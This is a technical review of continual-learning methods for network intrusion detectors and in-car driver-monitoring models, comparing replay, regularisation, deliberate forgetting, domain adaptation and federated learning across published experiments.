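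Each attack had three variants (constant, switching on and off, and changing gradually), and each variant was tested in networks of 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes, which makes 48 domains. The researchers ran each domain 20 times. The detector was a small recurrent neural network, a model designed for sequences. Each node reported seven routing statistics every minute, and the detector took the mean and standard deviation of each statistic across all nodes as input.

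The order of the domains might affect forgetting, so the researchers tried four orders. One was random. The other three were based on how well a model trained on each domain worked on the rest, and went from the most to the least generalizable domain, from the least to the most, and back and forth between the two extremes. The table gives F1 averaged over the four orders, and the range across orders for the other measures. Training time is relative to the fastest method on each domain.

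| Method | Blackhole F1 | Flooding F1 | Local-repair F1 | Worst-parent F1 | Mean stability | Plasticity | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.45 | −0.31 to −0.38 | 0.13–0.40 | 1.0–1.2 |
| Replay | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.63 | −0.11 | 0.31–0.32 | 1.5–1.9 |
| EWC | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.15 to −0.28 | 0.08–0.19 | 4.5–5.6 |
| SI | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.06 to −0.09 | 0.03–0.06 | 1.1–1.3 |
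| LwF | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.10 to −0.26 | 0.07–0.14 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Generative replay | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.42 | −0.28 to −0.35 | 0.13–0.38 | 2.0–2.5 |

Replay had the highest F1 on every attack and was equally stable in all four orders. SI forgot the least, so an operator who looked only at forgetting would have chosen it, but it learned very little. Each update raised its score on the new domain by only 3 to 6 points, and on local-repair attacks it ended with a lower score than plain fine-tuning.

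Plasticity scores can also be misleading. Fine-tuning reached 0.40 in one order, higher than replay, but part of this may be relearning. A model that has forgotten patterns shared by several domains scores low just before the next update, so it then appears to learn a lot from that update.

All of the experiments were simulated, with no physical noise in the traffic, and the researchers did not measure memory or energy use on real devices. Even replay's F1 of 0.64 on blackhole attacks would be weak for a detector in service. The researchers did not compare any method with a model retrained on all 48 domains, so it's impossible to tell how much of that weakness comes from forgetting and how much from the difficulty of the task.

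### Discarding old examples on purpose

Replay assumes that old examples are worth keeping. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Learning with Strategic Selection and Forgetting for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that outdated examples can slow a detector's adaptation. Their method, SSF, discards many of them when the traffic has changed strongly. Each update has four steps:

1. Run the current detector on the buffer and on the new, unlabelled traffic, and compare the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.
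2. Find the old examples whose scores together best match the distribution of new scores. Then find the new examples that fill in what the old ones don't cover.
3. If the test found no drift, have analysts label k new examples and replace k old ones. If it found drift, discard every old example that step 2 did not select, even if there are far more than k. Fill the space with k examples labelled by analysts and with others that the detector labels itself.
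4. Fine-tune on the buffer, giving new examples more weight. Add the LwF penalty only if there was no drift.

With labels for 1% of new traffic, SSF reached an F1 of 91.9% on NSL-KDD, against 87.7% for ordinary replay and 86.1% for a detector with no updates. On UNSW-NB15, another public dataset, SSF reached 91.4%, against 86.9% for replay. Most of the gain came from choosing examples well. Choosing them at random in step 2 lowered F1 by 2.9 points on NSL-KDD and 2.6 on UNSW-NB15, while switching off the deliberate forgetting lowered it by only 1.5 and 0.6.

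The researchers tested SSF on the traffic that came after the drift and reported no separate score for older attacks, so their results don't show how much forgetting hurts detection of those attacks. The harm could be large, because SSF uses only the detector's scores to decide what to discard. Suppose a buffer contains 800 harmless flows and 200 attacks, and the detector scores only 2% of the new traffic as attacks. To match that 2% while keeping all the harmless flows, SSF would have to keep only about 16 of the attacks. It would discard the rest, whose labels are still correct, because attacks were rare in the new traffic.

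Other researchers' tests of SSF differ on whether it does worse on old attacks or new ones. *ACORN-IDS* (Fuhrman, Gungor and Rosing, 2026) found that an SSF-style buffer made its detector better on future attacks than reservoir sampling did, but the detector forgot substantially more. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (Zha, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested SSF on CICIDS-2017 and found that, after a shift within existing kinds of traffic, it still caught 98% of old attacks but only 30% of the new ones. The studies used different detectors and created the drift in different ways, so an operator would have to test SSF on its own traffic.

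### When forgetting is right

A detector should forget old training data when the labels have become wrong, as in the earlier example of theft through a file-sharing service. It should also forget inputs that can no longer occur, as when an update to the measuring software changes how it records every flow. An operator can sometimes correct the labels or convert the records instead of discarding them.

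An attack's absence is a much weaker reason to let a detector forget it. Harmless software usually disappears because people have stopped using it, but an attacker can choose when to bring an old attack back, and has a reason to do so once detectors miss it. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrograde malware attack, in which the attacker waits until a detector has had enough updates on new samples only, then releases old malware again, perhaps slightly modified. The paper presents this as a threat model, without a documented case, but the attack would require little skill because the malware already exists.

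Knapińska and Furdek (2026), in *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection*, measured what happens when old attacks return. Their data came from a laboratory optical network built with real equipment. Experimenters attacked it in six ways, such as injecting a jamming signal or squeezing the fibre. A small neural network received the measurements in batches of 100 and updated itself after each batch. Each update took about 5 milliseconds on a laptop. The attack changed every 200 batches, and the sequence restarted after all six attacks.

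Accuracy dropped each time a known attack returned. Reversing the order of the second round, which changed how long each attack had been absent, made almost no difference. A detector can therefore lose its ability to detect an attack soon after the attack stops, and a rule such as "keep everything from the past year" is useful only if the stored examples are used in training.

To address this, the researchers kept every past attack sample. If accuracy on a batch fell below 90%, the program replaced some harmless measurements with stored samples of the same attack until attacks made up half the batch. The detector then recovered about 13.5 batches sooner, which would be more than 22 hours at one measurement a minute from a single channel. But the method needs correct labels to detect a drop in accuracy, and because it acts only after the drop, it shortens the period of missed attacks but doesn't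 prevent it.

Storage is rarely a good reason to discard old attacks. Fifty examples of each of LAMDA's 1,380 malware families, with the 1,789 features per app that Rahman and colleagues used, would take about half a gigabyte. A reasonable policy is to delete old harmless traffic but keep some examples of every confirmed attack until someone shows that their labels are wrong or that the attack can no longer work.

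### Learning from normal traffic

A detector that learns only what normal traffic looks like has no attack types to forget, and it can in principle flag an attack that nobody has seen before. It can still forget old kinds of normal traffic. ACORN-IDS, the system that Fuhrman and colleagues built, updates such a detector without any labelled attacks. It uses a small set of traffic known to be harmless and a large unlabelled stream that contains both harmless traffic and attacks. For each update, it works as follows:

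1. Group the unlabelled flows into clusters of similar flows.
2. Treat a cluster as normal if at least one flow from the clean set falls in it, and as anomalous otherwise.
3. Train a neural network to turn each flow into a short list of numbers, h, so that normal flows lie close together and anomalous ones lie far away.
4. Using only the clean set, find the few directions in which h varies most (principal component analysis). Rebuild each h from those directions alone, and use the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version as the anomaly score.
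5. Raise an alarm when the score is more than two standard deviations above its average on clean flows that the program held back.

Two reservoir buffers, each holding up to 10,000 flows, carry old traffic into later updates. One stores clean flows, and the other stores flows from the stream with their assigned labels.

Fuhrman and colleagues tested ACORN-IDS on five public datasets, each divided into four or five stages. Each stage introduced new attacks and, in one scenario, new kinds of normal traffic. In that scenario, ACORN-IDS's average F1 at the end was about 18% higher than that of the best competing method. It had less of an advantage on attacks from stages it had not yet reached, where its average F1 was 57%, compared with 59% for a simpler novelty detector and 56% for principal component analysis alone, when both alternatives also had a buffer of normal traffic.

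The researchers describe forgetting as near zero, with a backward transfer of −0.7 points when normal traffic changed and −1.9 when it did not. However, their printed formula divides the total change by the number of pairs of stages instead of the number of earlier stages, which shrinks the result by a factor of 2.5 when there are five stages. By the usual definition, the averages would be about −1.6 and −4.3 points, which is still modest.

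The method depends on the clean set containing no attacks, and the researchers did not test what happens when it does contain some. Judging by the method's design, a single attack flow in the clean set is enough to mark its whole cluster as normal, so the network learns to place that attack among harmless traffic. The analysis in step 4 may also learn to rebuild the attack accurately, which lowers its anomaly score. The buffer can then carry the bad example into later updates.

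The fourth problem is that attacks among the held-back flows raise the alarm threshold. Suppose clean flows have an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, at 1.4. If 1% of the held-back flows are attacks with a score of 5, the average rises to 1.04 and the standard deviation to about 0.44, which moves the threshold to 1.93. The detector would then miss every attack that scores between 1.4 and 1.93, including types that were never in the clean set. Using the median and a measure of spread that ignores extreme values would reduce this effect, but it would not fix the cluster labels.

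Contamination is hard to rule out. A set of 10,000 flows that is 99.9% clean still contains ten attack flows. Even with no contamination, the threshold would flag about 2.3% of harmless flows if the scores followed a normal distribution. On the network with 10 million flows a day, that would mean about 230,000 false alarms daily.

### A test on enterprise traffic

Most of these results come from simulations, laboratories or old public datasets, but Zha and colleagues also collected several months of traffic in early 2026 from the external network of a large company that serves millions of users. The company's existing security system labelled the traffic, and experts checked the labels. The researchers treated the earlier months as old data and the later months as new. The later traffic contained previously unseen attacks and changes in normal use.

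The DriftXpert method stores no old traffic, because such records take up space and may reveal information about users and the organisation. Instead, it keeps the old model and uses it in three ways. An additional loss term trains the updated model to represent each new flow much as the old model does. DriftXpert also repeatedly averages the old and new weights in roughly equal parts. Finally, it freezes the first layer, which tends to contain the most general features.

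The researchers compared it with SSF, A-NIDS (which uses generative replay) and OWAD (which restricts changes to important weights). The table shows the share of attacks each model caught and the share of harmless traffic it wrongly flagged.

| Model | Old attacks caught | False alarms, old traffic | New attacks caught | False alarms, new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, no update | 95.0% | 3.3% | 89.1% | 1.6% |
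| Trained on new data only | 83.9% | 29.1% | 96.4% | 0.8% |
| DriftXpert | 96.1% | 19.9% | 98.1% | 0.8% |
| A-NIDS | 94.4% | 32.6% | 96.9% | 1.1% |
| SSF | 69.7% | 7.0% | 61.3% | 1.6% |
| OWAD | 10.6% | 9.5% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

DriftXpert caught 9 percentage points more of the new attacks than the old model and still caught old attacks as well as before. But the update caused forgetting on old harmless traffic, where the false-alarm rate rose from about 3% to 20%. An operator who checked only old attacks would have missed this forgetting.

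This matters only if enough of the old harmless traffic comes back. DriftXpert raises fewer false alarms than the old model on new traffic but many more on old traffic. The rates in the table imply that it raises fewer overall only if less than about 4.5% of harmless traffic follows the old patterns. At 10%, the false-alarm rate would be about 2.7% with DriftXpert and 1.7% with the old model. Seasonal business or the reversal of a software change could easily bring back that much old traffic.

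The researchers also report that only 1,357 of 42,875 flows sampled in a second month, about 3%, had shifted from the month before. Such a small shift is hard to reconcile with a 20% false-alarm rate on older traffic, unless much of the older traffic had stopped. The comparison includes no model trained on both old and new traffic, so it doesn't show how many of those false alarms the company could have avoided by keeping its data.

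Plain fine-tuning lost far more of the old attacks on the public data than on the company's data. After one shift in CICIDS-2018, a fine-tuned detector caught 99.9% of the new attacks but only 0.01% of the old ones, while DriftXpert caught 85% of the old ones. The model trained only on the company's new traffic still caught 84% of old attacks, perhaps because many attacks continued from month to month. Forgetting may therefore be milder on a live network than on datasets that separate attacks artificially, though one company's network is little evidence.

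### Continual learning or full retraining

Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) compared replay with full retraining in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*. They divided CICIDS2017 into four stages of two classes each, where seven of the eight classes were attacks, and used a neural network that relates a flow's features to one another.

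| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| Replay, 10% of each class stored | 0.9994 | 0.995 |
| Replay, 1% of each class stored | 0.9949 | 0.935 |
| LwF | 0.070 | 0.123 |
| EWC | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Storing 10% of the data worked almost as well as storing all of it. The lower macro-F1 with 1% stored is less certain than it looks because the researchers ran each method only once and the test set has only two flows of one class, Heartbleed. Missing one of those flows lowers macro-F1 by about 0.04.

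The test's design largely explains why fine-tuning failed almost completely. Harmless traffic appeared only in the first stage, which would never happen on a real network. When the researchers included it in every stage, fine-tuning ended with an accuracy of 0.77. But about 77% of the test flows are harmless, so labelling every flow harmless would give about the same accuracy. Macro-F1 was 0.35, which shows that the detector had still lost most of the attack classes.

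Sorting malware into families is harder. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that stores no examples. After training on new families, the method averages the old and new weights layer by layer, keeping more of the old values in layers that changed a lot. The test started with 50 families and added five at a time until there were 100. Average accuracy was 66% on both Windows and Android malware, compared with 88.5% on Windows and 86.1% on Android for full retraining. EWC, SI, LwF and a standard form of generative replay all stayed below 27%, and *MalCL* reached 54.5% and 59.0%.

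Well-chosen stored examples close most of that gap. Rahman and colleagues replay a mix of typical and unusual members of each malware family, because members of the same family can differ greatly. With up to 20,000 stored samples, their method reached 85.8% on the same 100 Windows families, though with a different neural network. Asadi and colleagues did not compare their method with this one, so their result doesn't show that averaging weights can replace good replay.

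Rahman and colleagues separated malware from harmless Android apps with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of full retraining, using 50,000 training samples instead of 680,000. The loss in malware detection could be larger, because malware was only about a tenth of the data. If all the additional errors were missed malware, the detector would miss roughly another 4% of the malware.

These results give replay a clear advantage in computation. If an operator collects 100,000 new examples a month and retrains on everything each month, 24 updates process 30 million examples for each pass through the data. Replay with 50,000 stored examples processes 3.6 million, about an eighth as many. Even so, full retraining overnight is often feasible for a small detector updated monthly. Ariffin and colleagues call full retraining infeasible for a security team, but they trained their own models on a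 single graphics card. Computation becomes a real obstacle when updates are hourly, the model is large, or the training has to run on a phone or sensor.

Storage is seldom the deciding factor in whether to keep old flow records. A record with 78 numerical features takes up about 300 bytes, so the 10% buffer in Ariffin and colleagues' test needs only about 21 megabytes. In *Replay or regret*, a thesis comparing continual-learning methods on two intrusion datasets, Costagliola (2026) also found that replay needed negligible storage. A full year of records from the 10-million-flow network would take up about 1.1 terabytes, which a company can store but a small device cannot.

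Privacy is a better reason to avoid storing data. Flow records show who communicated with whom and when, and a company may have no right to keep them or move them between sites. Removing addresses helps, but timing and size can still identify people or services. Replay reduces the amount of data at risk but does not eliminate it. A team can reduce that amount further by keeping attack examples for a long time and harmless traffic only briefly, though the enterprise results suggest this would raise false alarms if old harmless traffic returned.

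The buffer also needs protection from tampering. Ariffin and colleagues gave an attacker write access to it. When the attacker changed every stored label, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.005, even when the buffer held only 1% of each class. A more careful attacker altered the timing features of some stored examples and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 0.97, but in the six cases where the researchers could estimate the effect reliably, the detector let through at least 95% of attacks with the altered timing. Full retraining has the same weakness if someone tampers with the archive. A small buffer concentrates the risk because every later update reuses it, but it is easier to check by hand.

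Full retraining is therefore the sensible default when the operator can lawfully keep the data and finish training before the next update is due. When updates are needed sooner than full retraining allows, replay is worth its small loss, and the operator can still retrain on the full archive every few months to correct accumulated errors. Methods that store no examples make sense mainly when the law, a contract or the device prevents the operator from keeping any. Even then, the operator should compare the updated model with the old one on both attacks and harmless traffic, because an unchanged detector that misses 11% of new attacks may do less harm than an updated one that floods analysts with false alarms.

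## Updating driver-monitoring models for new drivers, cameras and cabins

Driver-monitoring models rarely face attackers, but their inputs change with every new customer and car model. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than for flow records because the training data show people's faces. Researchers have therefore tried making models less dependent on the driver and cabin, adapting them with unlabelled video, and training them inside the cars. Nearly all their tests cover a single change, such as a new sensor, rather than a series of updates.

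### What the camera records and what changes

Most camera-based systems classify single images or short clips. The insurer State Farm released a widely used image set for a 2016 competition. Its ten classes include safe driving, texting, drinking and reaching behind. Drowsiness systems detect signs such as yawns and closed eyes. The software usually combines results over time so one misread image doesn't set off a warning.

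New drivers differ in face, height, posture and habits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *100-Driver* that models based on facial features can fail when a driver puts on sunglasses or a mask. The seats, background and positions of the controls also differ between car models. Many systems use near-infrared cameras at night, so the lighting and the type of image change together.

Most of these are covariate shifts, but moving a camera can also remove information the model needs, which retraining can't recover. Wang and colleagues found that footage from a front-left camera was good for recognising yawns, while footage from front-right and side-right cameras was poor. The side-right camera was best for showing when a driver was using the navigation or entertainment system. A second camera can help, and averaging the predictions from the front-left and side-right cameras raised accuracy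 by up to 8.5 percentage points.

### Why test sets must separate drivers, vehicles and cameras

A distraction dataset often contains a few dozen people and thousands of nearly identical video frames. If researchers shuffle the frames before splitting them into training and test sets, the model will have trained on each test driver's face, clothes and car. *Keep Your AI-es on the Road* (2020) reports that a random split of the State Farm images gave results that "seemed too good". The researchers then held out every image of 5 of the 26 drivers.

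Other datasets have had the same problem. *Real-Time Driver State Monitoring Using a CNN Based Spatio-Temporal Approach* (2019) notes that the original split of the Distracted Driver Dataset puts the same people in training and test. *Driver Distraction Identification with an Ensemble of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a random split makes the training and test sets highly correlated, and adds a second split with 38 drivers for training and 6 for testing. Some papers don't disclose their splits, a practice that *Rethinking the Evaluation of Driver Behavior Analysis Approaches* links to inflated accuracy.

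*FedADAS* (Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues, 2026) simulated a fleet of 115 cars with one driver each and trained yawn classifiers for each car. The larger of two model designs averaged 98.2% accuracy on a car's own driver and 77.6% on the other drivers. The smaller design scored 97.2% and 67.6%. A random split can put the same driver in both the training and test data, so it measures something like the higher figures, while accuracy for a new customer would be closer to the lower ones. Each of these models trained mainly on one person, so the gap would probably be smaller for a product trained on many.

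Splitting training and test data by driver is not enough if every image comes from the same cabin and camera. A carmaker planning to use a model in a new van needs a test set from a van that contributed nothing to training, and the same applies to a new camera position. Testing each change separately before combining them also helps, because a low score on the combined test doesn't show which change caused it.

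The number of drivers also limits how precise a result can be. If accuracy varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test on six drivers has a standard error of about 4 points (10/√6), however many images it includes of each driver. A two-point improvement on such a test could easily come from the choice of drivers.

### What happens when the camera or car changes

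100-Driver was the largest public dataset of its kind when Wang and colleagues released it. It contains 470,208 images of 100 drivers in five vehicles, taken from four camera positions and showing normal driving and 21 kinds of distraction. The daytime images are in colour and the night images are near-infrared. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, and tested it on images from a different camera or type of vehicle.

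| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Camera at the front | Camera at the front | 68% |
| Camera at the front left | Camera at the front | 50% |
| Sedan, front-left camera | SUV, front-left camera | 36.2% |
| Sedan, front-left camera | Van, front-left camera | 5.2% |

Accuracy fell further as the angle between the training and test cameras grew. In the van, it was barely better than guessing, which would give about 4.5% with 22 equally common classes. The type of vehicle may not explain all of that loss, since the researchers recruited new participants for the van. But accuracy also fell when they trained on one individual car and tested on others, so a carmaker can't assume that two similar cars will give similar results.

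Poor results at night can come from a mismatch between training and test images rather than from the difficulty of the task. With the side-right camera, ResNet-50 scored 77.3% when trained and tested on daytime images, and 74.1% when trained and tested on night images. But models trained on daytime images did very poorly at night. The night images therefore contained most of the necessary information, but the models trained on daytime images had learned to find it only in colour.

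Even without a shift, no model in the main tests recognised more than 90% of normal driving. If a system classifies one image a second and the driver is attentive for 54 minutes of an hour, a 10% error rate on those images would produce 324 false detections. Combining images over time removes isolated errors, but it doesn't help if the same posture or cabin causes the same error for several seconds.

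The recorded behaviour is also less natural than in an ordinary drive, because a safety officer told participants which behaviour to perform, although not how to perform it. The participants were 20 to 60 years old, and the researchers didn't test whether accuracy varied with age or driving experience.

### Training a model to depend less on the driver and cabin

A carmaker would need fewer updates if the model's features (the internal numbers it uses to classify an image) carried little information about the person or car. Inoshita (2025), in *C-DIRA*, tried to remove that information from a small image network. Training works as follows:

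1. Use an existing image network to turn each picture into features.
2. Group similar pictures into 30 clusters and treat each cluster as a "pseudo-domain", a stand-in for a driver or environment.
3. Train one classifier to recognise the driver's behaviour and another to recognise the cluster.
4. Train the shared network to help the behaviour classifier and hinder the cluster classifier.

The last step uses a gradient reversal layer. The cluster classifier adjusts its own weights to reduce its error, L_cluster, but the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ before it reaches the shared network. In simplified form, the shared network therefore reduces

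L_behaviour − λ × L_cluster

If the cluster classifier can no longer tell where a picture came from, the features should contain less information about the driver and surroundings.

The system also analyzes selected parts of an image in more detail when its first prediction has low confidence, which happened for 2.2% of the test images. On the State Farm data, it was 99.2% accurate, compared with 98.7% without the cluster training. But MobileNetV3, the ordinary small network Inoshita built the system from, scored 99.5%. These differences amount to only a few images in a test set of about 2,250.

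The same drivers could appear in training and test, so these scores are little guide to how well the model would work for new customers. Inoshita's stated reason is that the dataset has no driver identifiers, but other researchers have split the same images by driver. In a harder test, Inoshita removed one cluster at a time from training. C-DIRA did about as well as the ordinary network on larger clusters and better on small ones. However, the clusters don't correspond to individual drivers, so pictures of the same person may have remained in the training data.

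Clusters can also group recordings by behaviour instead of by domain. If a cluster consists mostly of people reaching behind their seats, hiding it from the model also hides evidence of that behaviour. Inoshita acknowledges that the clusters may not match the real domains. A carmaker that knows the driver, vehicle and camera for each recording can use those labels instead of clusters.

Other methods use such labels or change a different part of the model. *Cross-Camera Distracted Driver Classification Through Feature Disentanglement and Contrastive Learning* (Celona, Bianco and Napoletano, 2026) separates information about the camera's view from information about the driver's behaviour. *Enhancing Cross-Dataset Performance of Distracted Driving Detection With Score-Softmax Classifier* (2023) changes only the final classifier and reports better results across three datasets. The method also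 supports training on several datasets together, which is a sensible first step for a carmaker that already has recordings from several cabins.

### Adapting to a new sensor without labels

Sometimes a carmaker has plenty of video from a new sensor but no labels for it. Wang and colleagues tested five methods of adapting a model in this situation, using labelled daytime images and unlabelled night images. The best two performed nearly as well as a model trained on labelled night images, and sometimes better. Recording some unlabelled night drives may therefore be enough to adapt a model to a new sensor, at least when the camera position and vehicle stay the same.

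*Cross-View Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Driver Monitoring System* combines several camera positions with a change from infrared to colour. The researchers used Drive&Act, a dataset in which several cameras film the same activity at once. Their method has two phases:

1. Train on labelled infrared clips from three cameras. Alongside the usual classification loss, a contrastive loss moves the features of clips closer together if they show the same activity, and farther apart if they show different ones.
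2. Add unlabelled colour clips from the first camera position. Give each one a pseudo-label, pair it with infrared clips of the same activity, and train the model to produce similar features for both.

For the second phase, the program calculates C_ij, the correlation between feature i in the infrared clips and feature j in the paired colour clips. It then reduces

L = Σ (1 − C_ii)² + λ × Σ C_ij², with the second sum over all i ≠ j

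The first sum is small when each feature responds in the same way to both sensors. The second penalises different features for carrying the same information. The model continues to train on the labelled infrared clips with its lower layers fixed.

The table gives accuracy, in percent, for the better of the two networks tested.

| Training | Infrared, camera 1 | Infrared, camera 2 | Infrared, camera 3 | Infrared, unseen camera 4 | Colour, camera 1 |
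|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 only | 89.0 | 22.3 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 42.0 |
| Phase 1 only | 90.0 | 84.2 | 80.9 | 38.6 | 37.1 |
| Adaptation to colour, without the contrastive loss | 90.0 | 21.2 | 35.2 | 21.6 | 88.7 |
| Both phases | 89.4 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 38.9 | 89.3 |

Each phase mainly improved accuracy under the shift it trained on. The full method beat the phase-1 model by 52 points on colour video, but the phase-1 model had never trained on colour. It beat adaptation alone by only 0.6 points. The high scores for cameras 2 and 3 depended on labelled clips from those positions. Accuracy was still below 40% on the unseen camera and 24.9% on a different dataset.

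The success on colour is a little surprising, because the phase-1 model classified only 37% of colour clips correctly. Many of the first pairs were probably wrong, but training still recovered. This may not happen with every sensor, and wrong pairs could teach the model to confuse two activities, so a carmaker should label a small sample from the new sensor before relying on the result.

The experiment did check for forgetting, and the original infrared view lost only 0.6 points during the second phase. But the labelled infrared clips stayed in training, much like a full replay buffer, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened if the carmaker had deleted them. For each network, the printed results for camera 1 are identical in the two middle rows, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The split into training and test clips balanced the activities, with no mention of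 keeping each driver's clips in a single set.

### Learning across a fleet

Federated learning trains a model on data that stay in the cars. In its standard form, FedAvg, a server sends the same model to every car, each car trains it on local data, and the server averages the returned weights and repeats the process. The server never receives the raw video, but Li, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* that weight updates can still reveal personal information and that malicious participants can send false updates.

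Federated learning can also work without a server. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Peer-to-Peer Federated Continual Learning for Naturalistic Driving Action Recognition*, pass one model from car to car in random order. Each car trains it for five passes through its own data, then sends it on. To limit forgetting, the loss includes a penalty for moving away from the weights that the car received:

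L = L_own driver + (μ/2) × ‖w − w_received‖²

This resembles elastic weight consolidation, except that it treats every weight as equally important. The learning rate also halves after each round through the fleet. Freezing the first three blocks of the network reduced the data each car had to send from 83 to 52 megabytes.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on 26 drivers from the State Farm dataset and 35 from a second dataset, leaving about a fifth of the drivers out of training. They measured accuracy on a car's own driver, on the other training drivers and on the drivers left out. On State Farm, a randomly chosen car's model was more accurate on the other training drivers than FedAvg's shared model, but on the second dataset it was less accurate. Every method had limited success on the left-out drivers until the researchers trained it briefly on those drivers' data.

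The State Farm images fell into three groups that matched the three vehicles used, so differences between cabins were larger than differences between people. Yuan and colleagues suggest grouping cars by characteristics such as vehicle model and camera angle before sharing updates. Grouping also reduces the number of cars each model must pass through, since passing a model from car to car through a large fleet would take far too long.

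Mujtaba and colleagues reduced the traffic further by sending predictions instead of weights. Each round of their system, FedADAS, has four steps:

1. Each car trains its own model on its driver's labelled images.
2. The model calculates the probability of a yawn for a set of images that all the cars share.
3. A server averages these probabilities and sends the averages back.
4. Each car trains its model to match them.

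The cars don't all need the same model, so an older car can use a smaller one. Each round transfers 0.02 megabytes per car, compared with 199.4 for FedAvg with the larger model. Over the experiment's 20 rounds, that is 0.4 megabytes instead of about 4 gigabytes. These figures leave out the shared images, which take up far more data. Each car contributed about 10% of its driver's images to the shared set, which reduces the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

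The table shows accuracy in percent. FedAvg has one figure per model because every car uses the same weights.

| Drivers | Small model: FedAvg | Small model: FedADAS, own driver | Small model: FedADAS, other drivers | Large model: FedAvg | Large model: FedADAS, own driver | Large model: FedADAS, other drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.6 | 99.4 | 62.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| 10 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 69.1 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
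| 25 | 96.3 | 98.5 | 84.0 | 96.0 | 99.3 | 94.7 |
| 115 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 77.6 |

FedADAS usually did better than FedAvg on a car's own driver, but its small model did much worse on other drivers at every fleet size. That model is only 0.6 megabytes, so even FedAvg would transfer just 24 megabytes over 20 rounds. For a small model, sending less data seems a poor reason to accept much worse results on other drivers. The test with 115 drivers used mirror cameras instead of dashboard cameras, so it's unclear how much of the final drop came from fleet size.

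Getting the labels is a harder problem. Both methods train on labelled images inside the car, but drivers don't label images of themselves yawning. Li and colleagues found very few federated studies that use unlabelled data. A carmaker could pay volunteers to provide labelled recordings, but it might then be able to train on them centrally, without a federated system.

### Adapting to one driver

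Some adaptation to each driver is useful. Suppose a drowsiness detector warns when a driver's eyelids open less than 6 millimetres. A driver whose eyes normally open 10 millimetres is well above that limit, but one whose eyes open only 7 millimetres when fully alert will get false warnings. Setting the limit at 60% of each driver's normal opening would lower the second driver's limit to 4.2 millimetres.

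The same adjustment is dangerous if the system learns the baseline at the wrong time. If the first driver sets off late at night with eyes already narrowed to 7 millimetres, the limit also becomes 4.2 millimetres, and the driver has to become much sleepier before the warning sounds. The system can't distinguish a tired person from an alert person with narrower eyes using this measurement alone.

A model that learns from one driver can similarly treat habitual distraction as normal. Suppose a system warns when the share of time spent looking away from the road is two standard deviations above the driver's average. For a driver with an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 points, it warns at 16%. For a driver who habitually checks a phone, with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 5 points, it warns only at 35%, even though this driver needs warnings more. Training on pseudo-labels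 can cause the same failure if the model labels phone use as normal driving.

It therefore makes sense to adapt the system to each driver's seat position, head shape and normal eye opening, but not to change what counts as dangerous. For example, the longest acceptable glance away from the road should have a fixed upper limit, and regulators may set one. The system can start with a cautious default for an unknown driver, then learn that driver's baselines from periods when other evidence suggests the driver is alert. Before accepting any adapted model, the program should test it on stored examples of clear distraction and drowsiness from other people.

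*PCIAFL*, which infers driving behaviour from a vehicle's motion, takes a riskier approach. Cars share most of the network, but each adapts its own final classifier, the part that decides whether behaviour is risky. Training gives more weight to errors on rare, risky behaviour, which should help, but this depends on correct labels, which can't be inferred from a driver's usual behaviour.

A model adapted to one person may also work badly when someone else drives. In the 115-driver test, performance differed by 21 to 30 points between a car's own driver and other drivers. A shared car should therefore either recognise a change of driver or return to the general model at the start of each trip.

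None of these experiments measured false or missed warnings in ordinary driving, or compared them by age, skin tone or use of glasses. The behaviour in 100-Driver was scripted, a truck towed the cars in the State Farm recordings, and the cars in Yuan and colleagues' second dataset were stationary. To find out whether a software fix helps some drivers and harms others, a carmaker would need consent to review samples from both versions of the software, including periods without a warning.

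### One new domain or a series of updates

The night and infrared-to-colour experiments each adapted a model once. FedADAS trained for 20 rounds, but the drivers and their data stayed the same throughout each experiment. Its fleets of 3, 10, 25 and 115 drivers were separate experiments, so they don't show whether models keep what they learned from the first three drivers as a fleet grows.

None of these distraction and drowsiness studies added new drivers, cameras or cabins in sequence and reported the results on each earlier one after every update. Yuan and colleagues came closer by training their model on one driver after another and testing it on other drivers' data, but they averaged those scores without separating the drivers it had just been trained on from those it had been trained on much earlier.

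*Continual Learning for Behavior-based Driver Identification* (Fanan, Dalle Pezze and colleagues, 2025) does test repeated updating, but for a different task. Its model identifies who is driving from signals such as steering and braking, which could help detect theft. The data cover ten drivers. The researchers added two drivers at a time over five stages in one test, and in another started with two and added the rest one by one, for nine stages in total. After each stage, they tested the model on every driver it had learned so far.

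A replay method that also preserves the old model's outputs was 11% less accurate than a model trained on all the drivers together. The researchers reduced this gap to 2% by assuming that predictions close together in time should agree, since the same person usually drives for more than a few minutes. That assumption works well for identifying drivers, but attention can change within a second. The 2% figure probably doesn't apply to distraction detection, because a detector that relied too heavily on the assumption might miss a short look at a phone.

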